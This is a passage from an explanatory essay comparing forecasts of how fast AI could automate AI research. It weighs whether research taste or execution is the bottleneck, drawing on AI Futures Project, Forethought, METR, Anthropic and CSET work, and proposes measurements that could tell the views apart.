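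With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, taste alone produces this acceleration in 38% of simulations. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence, but they need more compute or time. Lifland thinks a fast transition is more likely than in the simulations, partly because a company with unlimited labour could switch to research that needs less compute. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the compute limit as fixed.

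The model also combines people's taste in a questionable way. It averages taste across a company's researchers and lets AI replace whoever it can beat, starting with the weakest. In practice, a few senior people choose the direction for everyone else, so an AI as good as the median researcher might change very little, while one that could advise the research director well might change a lot.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in a later 2026 update.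 These dates are for automating coding, and automated research taste could follow within months or take many years.

### Models that treat research as one kind of labour

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts after AI has automated AI research. It holds computing power constant and assumes that cognitive labour for research rises in proportion to the level of the software. It also assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power.

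In a simple version of such a model, software grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × S^(1 − β), where *L* is all cognitive labour, from debugging to choosing research questions, and *λ* is the gain from adding more of it. When labour is proportional to software, growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. The same comparison matters in the AI Futures Model, but labour there doesn't include all of these tasks. The *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* model builds on earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, and adds estimates of the initial speed-up and of how far software could improve before reaching its limits. It can be used to study what happens after AI can do all of the research, but not what happens if AI does everything except choose the research questions.

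METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also doesn't separate taste from engineering. It favors a simpler model because one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Model can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting is whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. A simpler model avoids some of these guesses, but it assumes that taste and engineering will advance together.

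| Model | How it treats ideas | When progress accelerates by itself | Main values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of research effort, and a possible bottleneck | When the product of three elasticities exceeds 1 | About 1 and 6.5, so the third must exceed 0.15; their estimate is 0.09 |
| AI Futures Project | Taste multiplies the value of every experiment | Through taste alone, if *m* > *β* | 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings |
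| Forethought | Part of cognitive labour, which AI has already automated | If *λ* > *β* in the simple version | Compute constant; half of recent progress from software |

### Anthropic's case for execution

In response to the objection that choosing problems matters most, Anthropic argues that acceleration would continue even if Claude never learned to do it well. It believes that big ideas are rare and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this work, so the pace would depend mostly on how fast a company can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

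Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people do only that and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before. By Amdahl's law, if direction takes 5% of the time, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times as fast. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Output could therefore grow much more before direction becomes the limit. At 20 times the old speed, a year of progress would take less than three weeks, which would alarm many people even if research never got any faster.

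The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence for this view, since it came mainly from AI assisting people.

AI systems can also take over work that now counts as direction rather than execution. By Anthropic's count, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In these tasks the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, so Claude has to make choices that a person would once have made. If each new model takes over a little more of the deciding, the limit Amdahl's law sets on the speedup rises, for example from 10-fold to 20-fold when the human share of the work falls from 10% to 5%. Anthropic also suggests that AI systems may fail at research taste for a time and then learn it, as with explaining jokes.

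### Replies to the case for execution

Faster execution can keep accelerating research only until people's part of the work takes up nearly all the time. To accelerate further, the company has to hand more of the decisions to AI. So Anthropic's argument is convincing for a large speed-up, but much less convincing for one that continues without limit while people choose the direction.

Computing power could bring the limit much closer. According to Anthropic, the pace depends partly on how many experiments a company can run at once. If a company has no spare computing power, choosing experiments well is one of the few ways left to get more from each one. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Companies can buy more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite,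 so a company that kept its share could run about three times as many experiments each year as the year before without choosing them any better. But it would need some of that growth just to make up for improvements becoming harder to find.

How far labour can replace compute is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive.

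Another problem is that the share of time people spend on direction doesn't equal its share of the value. An afternoon that a research director spends choosing between two model designs may matter more than a month of coding. Two innovations produced most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which also suggests that a few ideas can matter a lot, although these two took years of scaling to have that effect.

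People who steer more research may steer it less carefully. If a researcher oversees five times as many experiments but the success rate drops from 2% to 1%, the company gets only 2.5 times as many improvements. No company has published data on whether this is happening. Running more experiments could also improve people's judgement, because they would see the results of their choices sooner. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that learned from early results did much better than agents that committed to ideas in advance, so being able to run experiments easily may partly make up for weak research taste when tests are quick.

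### The range of expert views

CSET's report on automated AI research came out in January 2026, but it describes a workshop from July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. The report describes four ways that automation could go:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, and the productivity gain grows from about 20% to 10-fold, 100-fold and beyond. Tasks that are hard to automate at first only delay this, because faster progress soon overcomes them.
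- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more of the research, but each improvement takes so much extra effort that progress levels off early.
- In the Amdahl's law version, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but can't come up with whole new research programmes. People stay closely involved, and progress remains manageable.
- In an expanding pie, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do and that further progress requires. Research may go very fast, but people stay central to it.

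Only the Amdahl version depends directly on AI being bad at ideas. In a fizzle, AI could have excellent research taste and still run out of improvements that are worth the effort. If the pie expands, the new work could include new kinds of choices, such as deciding which of ten thousand AI-written results deserve attention.

Most of CSET's participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very capable systems or slower progress that stopped short of human ability in some important area. CSET found that new evidence might not change their minds. If AI automates many more tasks, the first group can say that this will speed up the automation of the rest, and the second can say that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%, which fits both views.

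In a separate METR pilot study from August 2025, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These forecasts and the CSET workshop predate most of the recent rise in the use of agents, so some participants may have changed their views.

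### Observations that would separate the two positions

The most direct evidence would be the pace of progress after agents have taken over almost all the execution. If ideas are the main limit, the pace should rise and then level off while people still choose the direction. If progress keeps accelerating for several years without AI taking over those choices, Anthropic's argument would look right. A growing supply of chips could also keep progress accelerating, so the comparison has to account for compute.

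| What to measure | Expected if execution is enough | Expected if ideas are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress for a given amount of compute, once agents do nearly all the coding | Keeps rising while people choose | Levels off until AI chooses better |
| Improvements per 1,000 experiments | Can stay flat while progress speeds up, because experiments get cheaper | Have to rise for progress to speed up much |
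| Gain from doubling engineering labour with compute fixed | Large | Small |
| Gain from better choices with labour and compute fixed | Small | Large |

Companies could estimate the third row cheaply with a survey. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence. An experiment that randomly varied how many researchers and how much compute each team had would give stronger evidence, and using agents as the extra labour would make it less expensive. The survey should also ask about good judgement separately, because twice as many researchers would bring extra ideas as well as extra code.

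For the last row, a company could run a trial in which two groups get the same agents and the same computing power for 1,000 experiments each, with people choosing the experiments in one group and AI choosing them in the other. If the success rates were 2% and 4%, the company would expect about 20 improvements in one group and 40 in the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With only 250 experiments each, it would expect five and ten, and chance could easily explain the difference. Comparing the value of the improvements as well as their number would take far more experiments, since one breakthrough could outweigh all the rest.

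CSET also proposes some indicators that outsiders could follow if companies released the data. One is the ratio of compute used for human-designed experiments to compute used for AI-designed ones. A company that gives AI-designed experiments a large and growing share is risking its own money on the AI's research taste. Another is the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Hiring would change more slowly, but a company that stopped hiring junior engineers and kept recruiting research scientists would presumably expect to automate engineering before research.

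CSET knew of no benchmarks for the two hardest levels of research work, ideation and strategy, when it wrote its report. Tests of ideation such as *rTaste* and *IdeaTaste* have since appeared, but nobody has published a good test of setting a whole research agenda. Since each side can explain away almost any single result, forecasters should write down what they expect from these measurements before companies publish them, including which results would change their minds.
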